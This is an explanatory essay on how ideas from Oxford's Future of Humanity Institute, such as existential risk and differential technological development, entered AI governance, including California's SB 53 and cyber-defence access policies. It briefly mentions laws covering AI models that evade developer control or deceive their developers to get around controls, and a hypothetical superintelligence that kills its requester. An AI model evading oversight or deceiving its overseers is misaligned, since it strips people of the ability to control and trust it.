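# Ideas from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in AI governance

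## The Future of Humanity Institute and what it means for an idea to start there

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, including what might wipe it out, how future technologies might affect it, and how to reason about such questions with little evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 and directed it until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. It was never large, and many of its topics were ridiculed at first. Governments and AI companies have since adopted several of its terms.

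Much of that later interest falls under AI governance, the effort to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence through laws, treaties, technical standards, company rules and the bodies that enforce them. It differs from technical AI safety, the engineering work of getting AI systems to do reliably what their designers and users intend. People who work on AI governance often refer to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model may be ordinary two years later, so lawmakers who want a fixed threshold often base it on the amount of computing power used in training. People in the field also call AI "dual-use". In the narrow sense, a dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. For example, software that helps a delivery drone find its way can also steer a weapon. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*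 (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) uses the term more broadly, for anything that can serve beneficial or harmful ends, and applies it to the knowledge of how to design AI systems as well as to the systems themselves.

The work that links FHI to AI governance includes five ideas and two reports. The first idea is existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Information hazards are risks from spreading true information. The control problem is how to make a system do what its makers intend when it is far more capable than they are. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, civilisation almost certainly faces devastation unless policing and global governance become far stronger. FHI staff wrote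 the two reports with people from many other institutions. The 2018 report covers the malicious use of AI, and the 2020 report covers ways for AI developers to make claims that outsiders can check.

### Nineteen years at Oxford

Two accounts of the institute's history are especially useful, though neither is neutral. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's earliest hires, wrote the final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and warns at the outset that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) is more detached, but it relies mostly on former staff because Oxford answered his detailed questions with a stock statement.

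James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid for FHI, at first for only three years. In the early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of their effort went into the ethics of human enhancement, partly because an EU-funded project on that subject helped fund the institute. Catastrophe was already a second interest. In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom co-edited a book of essays on them, but AI was only one topic among several.

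FHI began to focus more on AI around 2011. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers over the next two years. According to Sandberg, staff then came to think that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting developers to apply it posed separate problems. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined to set up a Governance of AI Program, which grew into the institute's largest team. FHI peaked at about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic.

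In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI within the university, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and adds that it was occasionally relaxed through negotiation. The governance team left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

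Accounts of why FHI closed differ. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", though he concedes that FHI had put too little work into its relations with the faculty. Ough found former colleagues who were more critical of the institute. One wrote that it had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and another criticised Bostrom's management in a 2021 resignation letter. In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had made a racist statement and used a slur. The university suspended and investigated him, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist. According to Bostrom, the university denied that the email had anything to do with the closure and said that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. In its public statement, the university mentions only a regular review of research structures.

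OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of the laws and government bodies concerned with advanced AI came after it. By then the governance team had left and FHI could barely hire. Any effect the institute had on those laws must therefore have come largely through work it had already published or people who by then worked elsewhere.

### What the institute claimed for itself

Sandberg makes the boldest claim near the end of the final report, in a section on concepts. He finds it striking how many basic concepts "originally invented at FHI" have become almost commonplace in discussions of humanity's future. His list includes existential risks, information hazards, differential technological development and the unilateralist's curse, which is that when any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the chance that one of them acts by mistake grows with their number.

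The other entries include singletons (a world order with a single decision-maker at the top), astronomical waste (the value lost when civilisation delays its spread into space), crucial considerations (facts or arguments that would overturn a whole plan) and exploratory engineering (using known physics to work out what unbuilt machines could do). Whole brain emulation means copying the working structure of a brain into software. Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-run outcomes, grand futures concern the limits of what a spacefaring civilisation could achieve, and structured transparency is the use of technology to govern flows of information. Sandberg ends the list with "numerous concepts in technical AI safety", which he does not name there. He omits the vulnerable world hypothesis, although he discusses it elsewhere.

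Taken literally, "originally invented at FHI" is wrong for at least three of these ideas, as the final report itself shows. Sandberg's footnote traces differential technological development to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The term "existential risk" comes from the same paper. Sandberg elsewhere describes the 2003 paper on astronomical waste as "pre-FHI". In its closure statement, the Future of Humanity Institute claimed only to have been "involved in the germination of" a range of ideas, and its list of key papers marks the 2002 and 2003 papers as earlier than the institute. Journalists tend to drop the distinction. The subtitle of Ough's article, for example, credits the centre with having "brought us the concept of existential risk". The mistake is easy to make because most outsiders saw Bostrom and FHI as more or less the same thing.

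About thirty pages before the list of concepts, Sandberg grants that his survey of research topics may look like claiming credit, and says that for many of them FHI "was not the only early actor". Outside associates, many of them frequent visitors, often did most of the work of building a field, while FHI gave them a stable place to meet. That role is believable and probably important, but it is a weaker claim than having invented the ideas. Sandberg also applies "commonplace" only to discussions of humanity's future and the kind of analysis FHI did, where a word can be common without ever appearing in a statute.

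### Four kinds of origin

Bostrom coined two of the terms before FHI existed. He presented an early version of *Existential Risks* in Palo Alto in April 2001 and published the paper in March 2002, listing Yale as his affiliation. *Existential Risks* introduces both terms in the first person ("I shall call these existential risks"), which leaves little doubt that he coined them. FHI later built on the first term through books, papers, conferences and a community of researchers.

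Two other terms were coined during the institute's own years. In a draft of *Information Hazards* that gave FHI as his affiliation, Bostrom (2009) said that sorting such hazards into types would help to "create a vocabulary for discussing them"; the published version followed in 2011. The practice of withholding information is much older, and his examples of accepted ignorance include national security and trade secrets. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom 2019), also written at FHI, introduced the concept of a vulnerable world. The entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, points to an earlier version of the idea in a speech Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but adds that nobody before Bostrom had defined the hypothesis precisely.

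The control problem is harder to attribute to FHI, which gave a standard form to an older, scattered discussion. Bostrom's 2002 paper already has a short passage on "badly programmed superintelligence", in which a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the whole solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. That passage itself cites earlier writing. Sandberg says that the institute "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community", and the 2014 book then brought the result to a large audience.

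Both reports are joint work, and FHI's share of the authors was smaller in the second. The 2018 malicious use report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Seven of its 26 authors listed FHI as an affiliation, including the first author, Miles Brundage. Brundage had moved to OpenAI by the time *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) set out its proposals for verifiable claims. That report has 59 authors from 30 listed institutions. Five of the authors listed FHI, and none of them was among the five lead authors. Bostrom was not an author of either report. FHI included the 2018 report in its closing list of key papers but left out the 2020 one, which seems a fair measure of how far it regarded each as its own.

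The table goes by the source of the wording or the document, because the age of an idea is often impossible to fix.

| Case | Kind of origin | Date | FHI's part at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Bostrom's coinage before FHI | 2002 | None |
| Differential technological development | Bostrom's coinage before FHI | 2002 | None |
| Information hazards | Coinage at FHI | 2009 draft, 2011 publication | Sole author at FHI |
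| Control problem of superintelligence | Older idea, standard form at FHI | 2014 | Sole author at FHI |
| Malicious use report | Joint work | 2018 | 7 of 26 authors, including the first |
| Vulnerable world hypothesis | Coinage at FHI, with older versions | 2019 | Sole author at FHI |
| Verifiable claims report | Joint work | 2020 | 5 of 59 authors, none of them a lead author |

### The word, the idea and the cause

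A government can use a term without applying the idea behind it, and vice versa. One example is differential technological development. For biotechnology, Bostrom recommended in 2002 that people promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. A ministry that funds vaccine research and restricts work on weaponised pathogens puts this idea into practice, even if nobody there has heard the phrase. Another ministry might use the phrase in the introduction to its technology strategy and then subsidise all technologies alike.

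Neither case would show that FHI caused anything. Governments were paying for vaccines long before 2002, and a civil servant can pick up a fashionable phrase from almost anywhere. Crediting the institute requires some evidence of how the idea got from Oxford into the text.

Citations are the easiest evidence of an idea's influence to find. A citation shows that somebody involved knew the work, although officials also add references to decisions they have already made. In 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted the FHI philosopher Toby Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly, as Ough notes. The quotation shows that Ord's work had reached the speechwriters, but not whether it changed any policy.

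Contact between FHI authors and policymakers is suggestive in a different way, since advice can shape a text without being cited in it. Sandberg's report names eight people from FHI whom the UK Parliament invited to present to it, but whether they influenced policy depends on what they said and when. The report also includes a photograph, dated 2024, of Bostrom talking with Dragoș Tudorache, who helped to steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. Negotiators had reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, so that conversation, at least, is very unlikely to have shaped its main provisions.

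A borrowed definition is probably the best evidence of where an idea came from, because two people rarely choose the same odd wording by chance. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk describes an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A bill with similar wording almost certainly derives it from his paper, perhaps through several intermediate sources. If a bill refers only to "catastrophe" or to machines "out of control", the idea could have come from military planning, films or common sense.

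Even when an idea can be clearly traced from FHI to lawmakers, they might have done the same without FHI. This is most uncertain for the joint reports, because their other authors worked at places such as OpenAI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and could reach officials themselves. Credit is also harder to assign when people change jobs. The simplest rule is to use the affiliation each author gave at the time of the work. The same man was lead author of the 2018 and 2020 reports, but by this rule FHI gets credit only for his work on the first. It also gets no credit for the term "existential risk", which its founder coined before the institute existed.

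## Existential risk

Bostrom began his 2002 paper by sorting risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Their scope can be personal, local or global, and their intensity can be endurable or terminal. For one person, a car theft is endurable and a fatal car crash is terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom also counts severe brain damage or a life sentence as terminal for a person, and the equivalent for humanity is to survive but permanently lose most of its prospects.

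Bostrom counts a global catastrophe as existential only if humanity could not recover from it. He classes a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover from either. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities it hit, but he does not count it as existential.

Bostrom treats probability separately, as the best estimate people can make with what they know. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time.

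He then divided existential risks into four types. A bang is sudden extinction, such as from an engineered virus. In a crunch, people survive but never reach "posthumanity", a condition with abilities far beyond those of present humans. A shriek is a posthuman future that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, and a whimper is one that slowly loses the things we value. In his rough ranking of bangs, badly programmed superintelligent AI came only fourth, one place below the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down.

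At FHI, Bostrom restated the 2002 definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The paper kept both halves, extinction and lasting loss of potential, but specified that the extinction must be premature and that the potential must be for "desirable future development". It also expanded the grid so that scope could extend over many generations or nearly all future ones. An existential risk had to be "crushing" in severity and reach nearly all future generations. The paper replaced the four colourful names with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. All four refer to "technological maturity", when a civilisation has close to the maximum economic productivity and control over nature it could feasibly achieve.

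### What a millionth of a percentage point is worth

The 2013 paper is best known for its argument that reducing existential risk should come before nearly everything else. Bostrom starts from a comparison the philosopher Derek Parfit made between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would also prevent all later human history.

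Bostrom estimates the number of future lives by supposing that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, this comes to 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10², or 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is therefore worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives in expectation.

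This is his low estimate. If future minds run on computers and spread through space, he estimates at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives that figure a 1% chance of being right and considers reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. Multiplying these numbers gives 10³⁰ lives, but the paper's figure is equal to only 10²⁰, which is ten billion times smaller. His conclusion holds with either figure because the estimated number of future lives is so large.

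From this he derives a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He had already proposed it in 2002, and in both papers he says it is not an absolute principle, because there are other moral ends.

Bostrom states several of his premises: lives usually have positive value, the values of separate lives add up, and a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person is already alive. His argument depends heavily on the last premise. Some people think that we have strong reasons to help those who exist but no comparable reason to bring new people into existence. On that view, the 10¹⁶ future lives are left out of the calculation. With about eight billion people alive, the same cut in risk is then worth 80 lives.

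The calculation also assumes that if humanity escapes the catastrophe in question, nothing else will prevent it from reaching the full 10¹⁶ lives. Yet the same paper gives 10 to 20% as a typical estimate of existential risk for this century. If that risk recurred every century, humanity would last another five to ten centuries on average. At a billion lives per century, the tiny cut in this century's risk would save between 50 and 100 future lives, about a million times fewer than Bostrom's figure of a hundred million. That figure holds only if the present danger is temporary and near-perfect safety follows for millions of centuries. Toby Ord defends a version of this view in *The Precipice* (2020), which presents our era as a short period of unusually high risk and puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He may be right, but a claim about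 the next billion years is a forecast that the calculation cannot establish.

Even people who accept all the premises may distrust a method that multiplies very small probabilities by huge values. Suppose one programme will certainly save a thousand people, and another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the second is worth 10,000 lives in expectation and so ranks higher, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from zero, or from an equal chance that the programme makes matters worse. Bostrom comes close to this problem when he remarks that if someone saved a billion lives, the side effects on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives. If we cannot tell whether the side effects are good or bad, we cannot use the calculation to decide what to do.

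The usual reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. A policy that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the people alive today, even without counting future generations. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a policy report discussed below, adds an argument from fairness between generations. Governments already consider periods of up to a million years when they assess nuclear waste storage, and it would be odd to protect people that far in the future from radiation but not from never existing. The report also acknowledges reasonable disagreement about the ethics and warns against overconfidence in Parfit's and Bostrom's argument.

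This reply is good, but it drops the most striking part of the original case. A government that accepts it has a reason to work on large risks that it can measurably reduce, but not to fund every project that might reduce risk by a millionth of a percentage point. The case also now depends on the probability estimates, which Bostrom himself describes as heavily subjective.

### Whose potential?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp object to the definition of existential risk. They describe what they call a techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs: that a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, especially through posthuman ways of living; that missing this future would be an existential catastrophe; and that humanity has an overwhelming duty to avoid such a catastrophe, by exceptional actions if necessary. They accept that not every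 author in the field holds all three beliefs, but they find much of the approach in the most widely read works.

Bostrom's papers largely support these claims. Under the 2013 scheme, a peaceful world that settled a little above today's technological level and stayed there for a billion years, with everyone content, would be "plateauing", a form of permanent stagnation and therefore an existential catastrophe. Bostrom also writes that permanently ruling out the transformation of human biology might be one. On exceptional actions, the 2002 paper argues that other countries might have to use force against a country that insisted on developing self-replicating nanotechnology without adequate regulation, even before it had attacked anyone.

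Bostrom's partial defence, from 2013, is that his definition of existential catastrophe does not require it to be bad all things considered, which leaves some room for people who value other futures. But his maxipok rule is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, so under that rule the choice of definition determines what people should do.

A simpler answer is to drop the part about potential and count only extinction. People who have no interest in posthuman life can still agree that everyone's death would be a disaster. But this definition excludes some outcomes that almost everybody would call catastrophic. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a disaster whose survivors can never rebuild society, and also discusses a worldwide totalitarian state that new surveillance technology makes very hard to overthrow. Neither example depends on posthumanism. Cremer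 and Kemp's objection therefore seems decisive against using technological maturity as the yardstick, but much weaker against the general idea that humanity could survive and still lose nearly everything.

### Into government publications

FHI's definition of existential risk appeared in a British government publication in 2014. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter in the evidence volume of the annual report by the government's chief scientific adviser, repeats Bostrom's 2013 definition almost word for word.

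Most of Beckstead and Ord's chapter concerns dangers that people create, because humanity's long survival suggests that natural risks are low. Humans have been around for about 2,000 centuries. If natural risks had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping us out each century, the probability of surviving this long would be below 2%, so the true risk is probably lower. No comparable record exists for engineered pathogens or advanced AI. On AI, Beckstead and Ord cite a survey in which the median researcher gave an 8% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, but they warn against taking the number at face value, partly because only 29 of the 100 people approached had replied. They asked government to include existential risks in its horizon scanning and risk assessments. A notice at the front of the volume states that its contents are not the policy of any government, so the chapter is evidence that FHI's ideas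 reached Whitehall, but not much evidence that the government adopted them.

Finland's foreign ministry paid for the 2017 report. The Global Priorities Project, a policy group that worked with FHI, collected more than 100 proposals through workshops in Oxford and Helsinki and cut them to three: rules for research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, international exercises for engineered pandemics, and efforts to increase states' attention to existential risk. The report includes a short section on AI as one of the dangers, but none of the three proposals is specifically about AI. FHI reported that participants in one workshop often gave lower ratings to direct measures, such as persuading a large country to stockpile six months of food and fertiliser. It suggested that this might reflect who attended, or how undeveloped the strategies still were.

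This route seems to have reached its high point on 22 September 2021, when Boris Johnson quoted Ord at the United Nations. In *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, Johnson (2021) compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old who is "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble", a comparison Ord makes in *The Precipice*. But Johnson did not mention the book, and the speech was about climate change. He wanted commitments on "coal, cars, cash and trees" before the Glasgow climate summit, and his government had been pursuing those for other reasons.

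The vocabulary had entered diplomatic language by the time of the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), in which heads of state and government declared that they faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks". The General Assembly adopted the pact without a vote, together with a declaration on future generations. The 2017 report had called for a similar declaration, as the University of Oxford noted when announcing it. The resemblance suggests that the report may have had some influence, but many campaigns for future generations wanted the same thing, and "existential" is also an ordinary word for any very serious threat.

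The best-known text on existential risk from AI came from outside Oxford. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement refers only to extinction, so people with very different views of humanity's potential could sign it. It gives no probability and recommends no policy. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the purpose was to open up discussion and make widely known how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

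The warning quickly gained political attention. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament and called for a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel (ANSA, 2023). FHI had helped make such warnings respectable, but politicians probably found leading AI scientists much more persuasive than a philosophy paper.

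### What legislators kept

The United States put the term into federal law in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) defines "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Congress left lost potential out of the definition and used a separate term, "global catastrophic risk", for events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. The law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on both every ten years, including expert estimates for the next 30 years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, carried out the first assessment.

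The act overlaps with Bostrom's work in substance as well as vocabulary, since he called in 2002 for serious study of such risks and the act funds some. But the definition uses none of his distinctive wording. The pairing of the two terms suggests that the drafters knew the research literature, but doesn't show that they got the pairing from FHI.

California took a different approach in SB 53, a frontier AI law enacted on 29 September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious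 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that is already public in much the same form and harm from lawful federal activity.

| | Bostrom, 2013 | US federal law, 2022 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Existential risk | Existential risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Outcome | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | Human extinction | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
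| Cause | Any | Any | A frontier model, in one of three ways |
| Who must act | Nobody in particular | The federal government | AI developers |

In Bostrom's first grid, an accident that just passes California's threshold would be local, and endurable for everyone except the victims. An accident that killed everyone alive would be about 160 million times deadlier. The law covers extinction caused by an AI system that escapes control, because extinction kills more than 50 people, but its definition doesn't distinguish extinction from the smaller accident. Unlike Bostrom's concept, the definition doesn't consider permanence or future generations. It also leaves out slow disasters, since a gradual slide into stagnation or tyranny might never include a single incident large enough to meet the threshold.

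Legislators had good reason to make the change, because a court can count deaths and damaged property, but nobody can prove in court that humanity has lost most of its potential. The exact number is a political choice, and an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The "foreseeable and material" standard also requires firmer grounds than Bostrom's view, in which a risk exists as long as nobody can rule it out.

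Under SB 53, large developers must publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risk and follow them. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend updates to the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. This review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so its figure of 50 will stay unless the legislature revisits it.

### Extinction and present harms

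Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already causes. SB 53 gives this complaint some support. The law firm Goodwin points out in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the law concentrates on catastrophe rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

Bostrom's argument also supports the charge of distraction. In 2002 he called the worst wars and epidemics "mere ripples" for humanity as a whole, and in both papers he complained about money and effort going to "feel-good projects". Anyone who follows maxipok wants to move resources away from smaller harms. Critics call this distraction, while supporters of maxipok consider it correct prioritisation. Whether it is correct depends on the contested premises behind the figure of 10¹⁶ lives.

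Public debate may not work like this. A parliament can pass more than one law, and attention to one danger can make people more interested in regulating a technology as a whole. In *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, von der Leyen (2023) quoted the extinction warning and also praised the EU's digital laws for protecting fundamental rights, presenting the two concerns as parts of one programme. Some measures serve both purposes. Bostrom himself noted that disease monitoring, quarantine drills and stocks of antidotes would help against an ordinary epidemic as well as an extreme one.

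The overlap is smaller for AI. SB 53 requires developers to report certain safety incidents to California, but these involve physical injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The law doesn't require a report when a company's model rejects qualified job applicants because of their race, so those applicants have to rely on a different law for protection.

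## Differential technological development

In the 2002 paper that introduced existential risk, Bostrom doubted that banning a technology that might end civilisation would usually work. If a technology is feasible and could make a lot of money, somebody will probably develop it, and a ban is especially hard to enforce when the work needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban can still be good enough when violations do limited damage, as with a few illegal producers of ozone-destroying chemicals. But a single laboratory that breaks a ban on self-replicating machines could destroy the biosphere.

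Bostrom thought people had more power over the speed and order in which technologies arrive than over whether they arrive at all, so his principle of differential technological development aims to put protective technologies in place before dangerous ones. For nanotechnology, this meant deploying defences before many independent powers acquired the means to attack.

The principle is compatible with a fairly strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom conjectured that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops. He could consistently restate the principle in the same chapter because the conjecture leaves open when each capability will arrive. The principle would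 fail only if the order in which they arrive were also fixed.

People tried to favour defence long before the principle had a name. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States period, who developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack. They aimed to make aggressive war impractical.

It is often hard to say which technologies are protective. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between nanotechnological weapons and adequate defences. He also saw a strong initial case for developing surveillance technology as vigorously as possible, since it would make regulations easier to enforce. By 2014 he gave much more weight to the dangers of superintelligence itself, and saw a reason to prefer a later arrival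 in that it would leave more time to learn how to control it.

### What a few years are worth

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 10 and a complete defence against it in year 15, with a 2% chance of disaster in each year between. The chance of getting through all five years is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the total risk is about 9.6%. If a government delays the dangerous technology by three years and advances the defence by one, the gap shrinks to one year and the risk falls to 2%.

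| Dangerous technology arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 9.6% |
| Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 | 7.8% |
| Year 13 | Year 15 | 2 | 4.0% |
| Year 13 | Year 14 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Year 13 | Year 18 | 5 | 9.6% |

In the last row, the delay also holds up the defence, perhaps because the same laboratories work on both. Everything happens three years later and the risk is the same as before.

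The example assumes that the defence works perfectly. If it only halves the yearly risk to 1%, the total risk up to year 50 is about 36% on the original schedule and 32% on the improved one. In that case, four years of better timing reduce the risk much less than a better defence would. The calculation also applies only to dangers that build up over time, which Bostrom calls state risks. He distinguishes them from step risks, which come from making a transition, such as switching on the first superintelligent machine. Shortening the wait does not reduce a step risk, but lengthening it might if people use the time to prepare.

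### Safety, defence and substitutes

In 2022 Sandbrink, Hobbs and three colleagues gave the principle a slightly shorter name and a more practical form. Their paper, *Differential technology development*, sorts risk-reducing technologies into three kinds. A safety technology makes a risky technology less harmful, a defensive technology protects people from the harm, and a substitute provides similar benefits with less risk. For climate change, equipment that captures carbon dioxide at a power station would be a safety technology, a sea wall would be a defensive technology, and a wind turbine would be a substitute.

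A substitute for a risky technology can spread without regulation if it is cheap enough, because users gain by switching. A safety technology needs the cooperation of whoever builds or runs the risky system, and an attacker will leave it out. Defensive technologies are therefore the most useful against deliberate attacks, because they don't need the attacker's cooperation.

An early version of the paper *Differential technology development* uses low-emission energy to show that societies can already favour some technologies over others. This is good evidence that governments can influence which technologies become cheap first, but the harm from fossil fuels was well known by the time they tried. Governments would have to act more on forecasts for synthetic biology and AI, where the 2022 paper considers the approach particularly promising. According to the paper, it is only sometimes possible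 to predict a technology's effects and change its timing. Its subtitle also became more modest, changing from "a responsible innovation principle" to "an innovation governance consideration".

The authors announced the paper in a forum post, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, where they wrote that it had been "in the works at FHI for a while". They credited *Superintelligence* with the concept and acknowledged that most discussion of it had stayed within a limited community.

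### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought a version of the idea to a wider audience in 2023 under the name "d/acc". Buterin explained in *d/acc* (2025) that the "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive. The name is a response to "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, whose supporters want to speed up technology in general.

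Buterin keeps Bostrom's preference for protective technologies but rejects relying on a trusted authority. In Bostrom's 2002 version, technologies that help attack and defence equally are neutral in general. They count as an advantage when "responsible" countries develop them, because they increase those countries' superiority over potential enemies. Buterin prefers protection that works no matter who is in charge, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He also emphasises speeding up defensive technologies more than slowing down dangerous ones, although his 2025 essay considers legal liability for AI and a way to temporarily cut the world's computing power in an emergency.

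*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether Buterin's plan can last. The post objects that the plan needs people to build only approved technologies, and to keep rewarding one another for it long after its present supporters are dead, even though culture tends to follow incentives. Subsidies could change the incentives, but somebody would then have to decide what counts as defensive, which would bring back part of the central authority Buterin wanted to avoid.

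The idea has found some support in Britain. Matt Clifford, who co-led the first AI Safety Summit there in 2023, called it "one of the most important ideas in the world today". The start-up incubator he co-founded then launched a programme for companies working on it, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin. Clifford has since described it as "building the infrastructure for the future where our values win", which could cover almost any national technology policy. Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* quotes him but gives a more useful version, which is to choose areas where technology is likely to favour defence, develop those technologies first, and plan how to get them to defenders.

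The phrase "differential technological development" does not appear to have entered any major law or national AI strategy, in either spelling, but the idea is easier to find. A 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, called for an assessment of how AI applied to biology could reduce biosecurity risks. *Enhancing biosecurity with language models* cites this passage as support for defensive work. Like public spending on vaccines, however, the order is weak evidence of FHI's influence.

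### Giving defenders the model first

Cybersecurity is the clearest case of the principle in AI, but applying the principle there requires changing it. A model that can find flaws in a program for its maker to repair can also find them for an attacker. Because defense and attack use the same skill, a developer cannot release the defensive skill first, but it can choose who gets the model first.

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed this approach under the name "differential access" in the report *Asymmetry by Design*. Developers would make low-risk capabilities widely available and control the distribution of riskier ones. Only selected defenders would get the most dangerous capabilities, which are comparable to those of a nation state. In the memo *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, IAPS recommends that developers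 choose these defenders by how securely they can use the tools and how much society depends on the defenders. These criteria can conflict if a critical organisation, such as a hospital, has few security staff, so IAPS also wants governments to provide grants, training and technical help. The memo builds on the White House's AI Action Plan, which encourages operators of critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defence.

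Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted something close to the strictest option on 7 April 2026. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received the model for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to use the time until then.

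Nine weeks later, the company announced Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for the public. Its safeguards block some high-risk cybersecurity requests and pass them to another model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. This is far more centralised than the protection Buterin had in mind.

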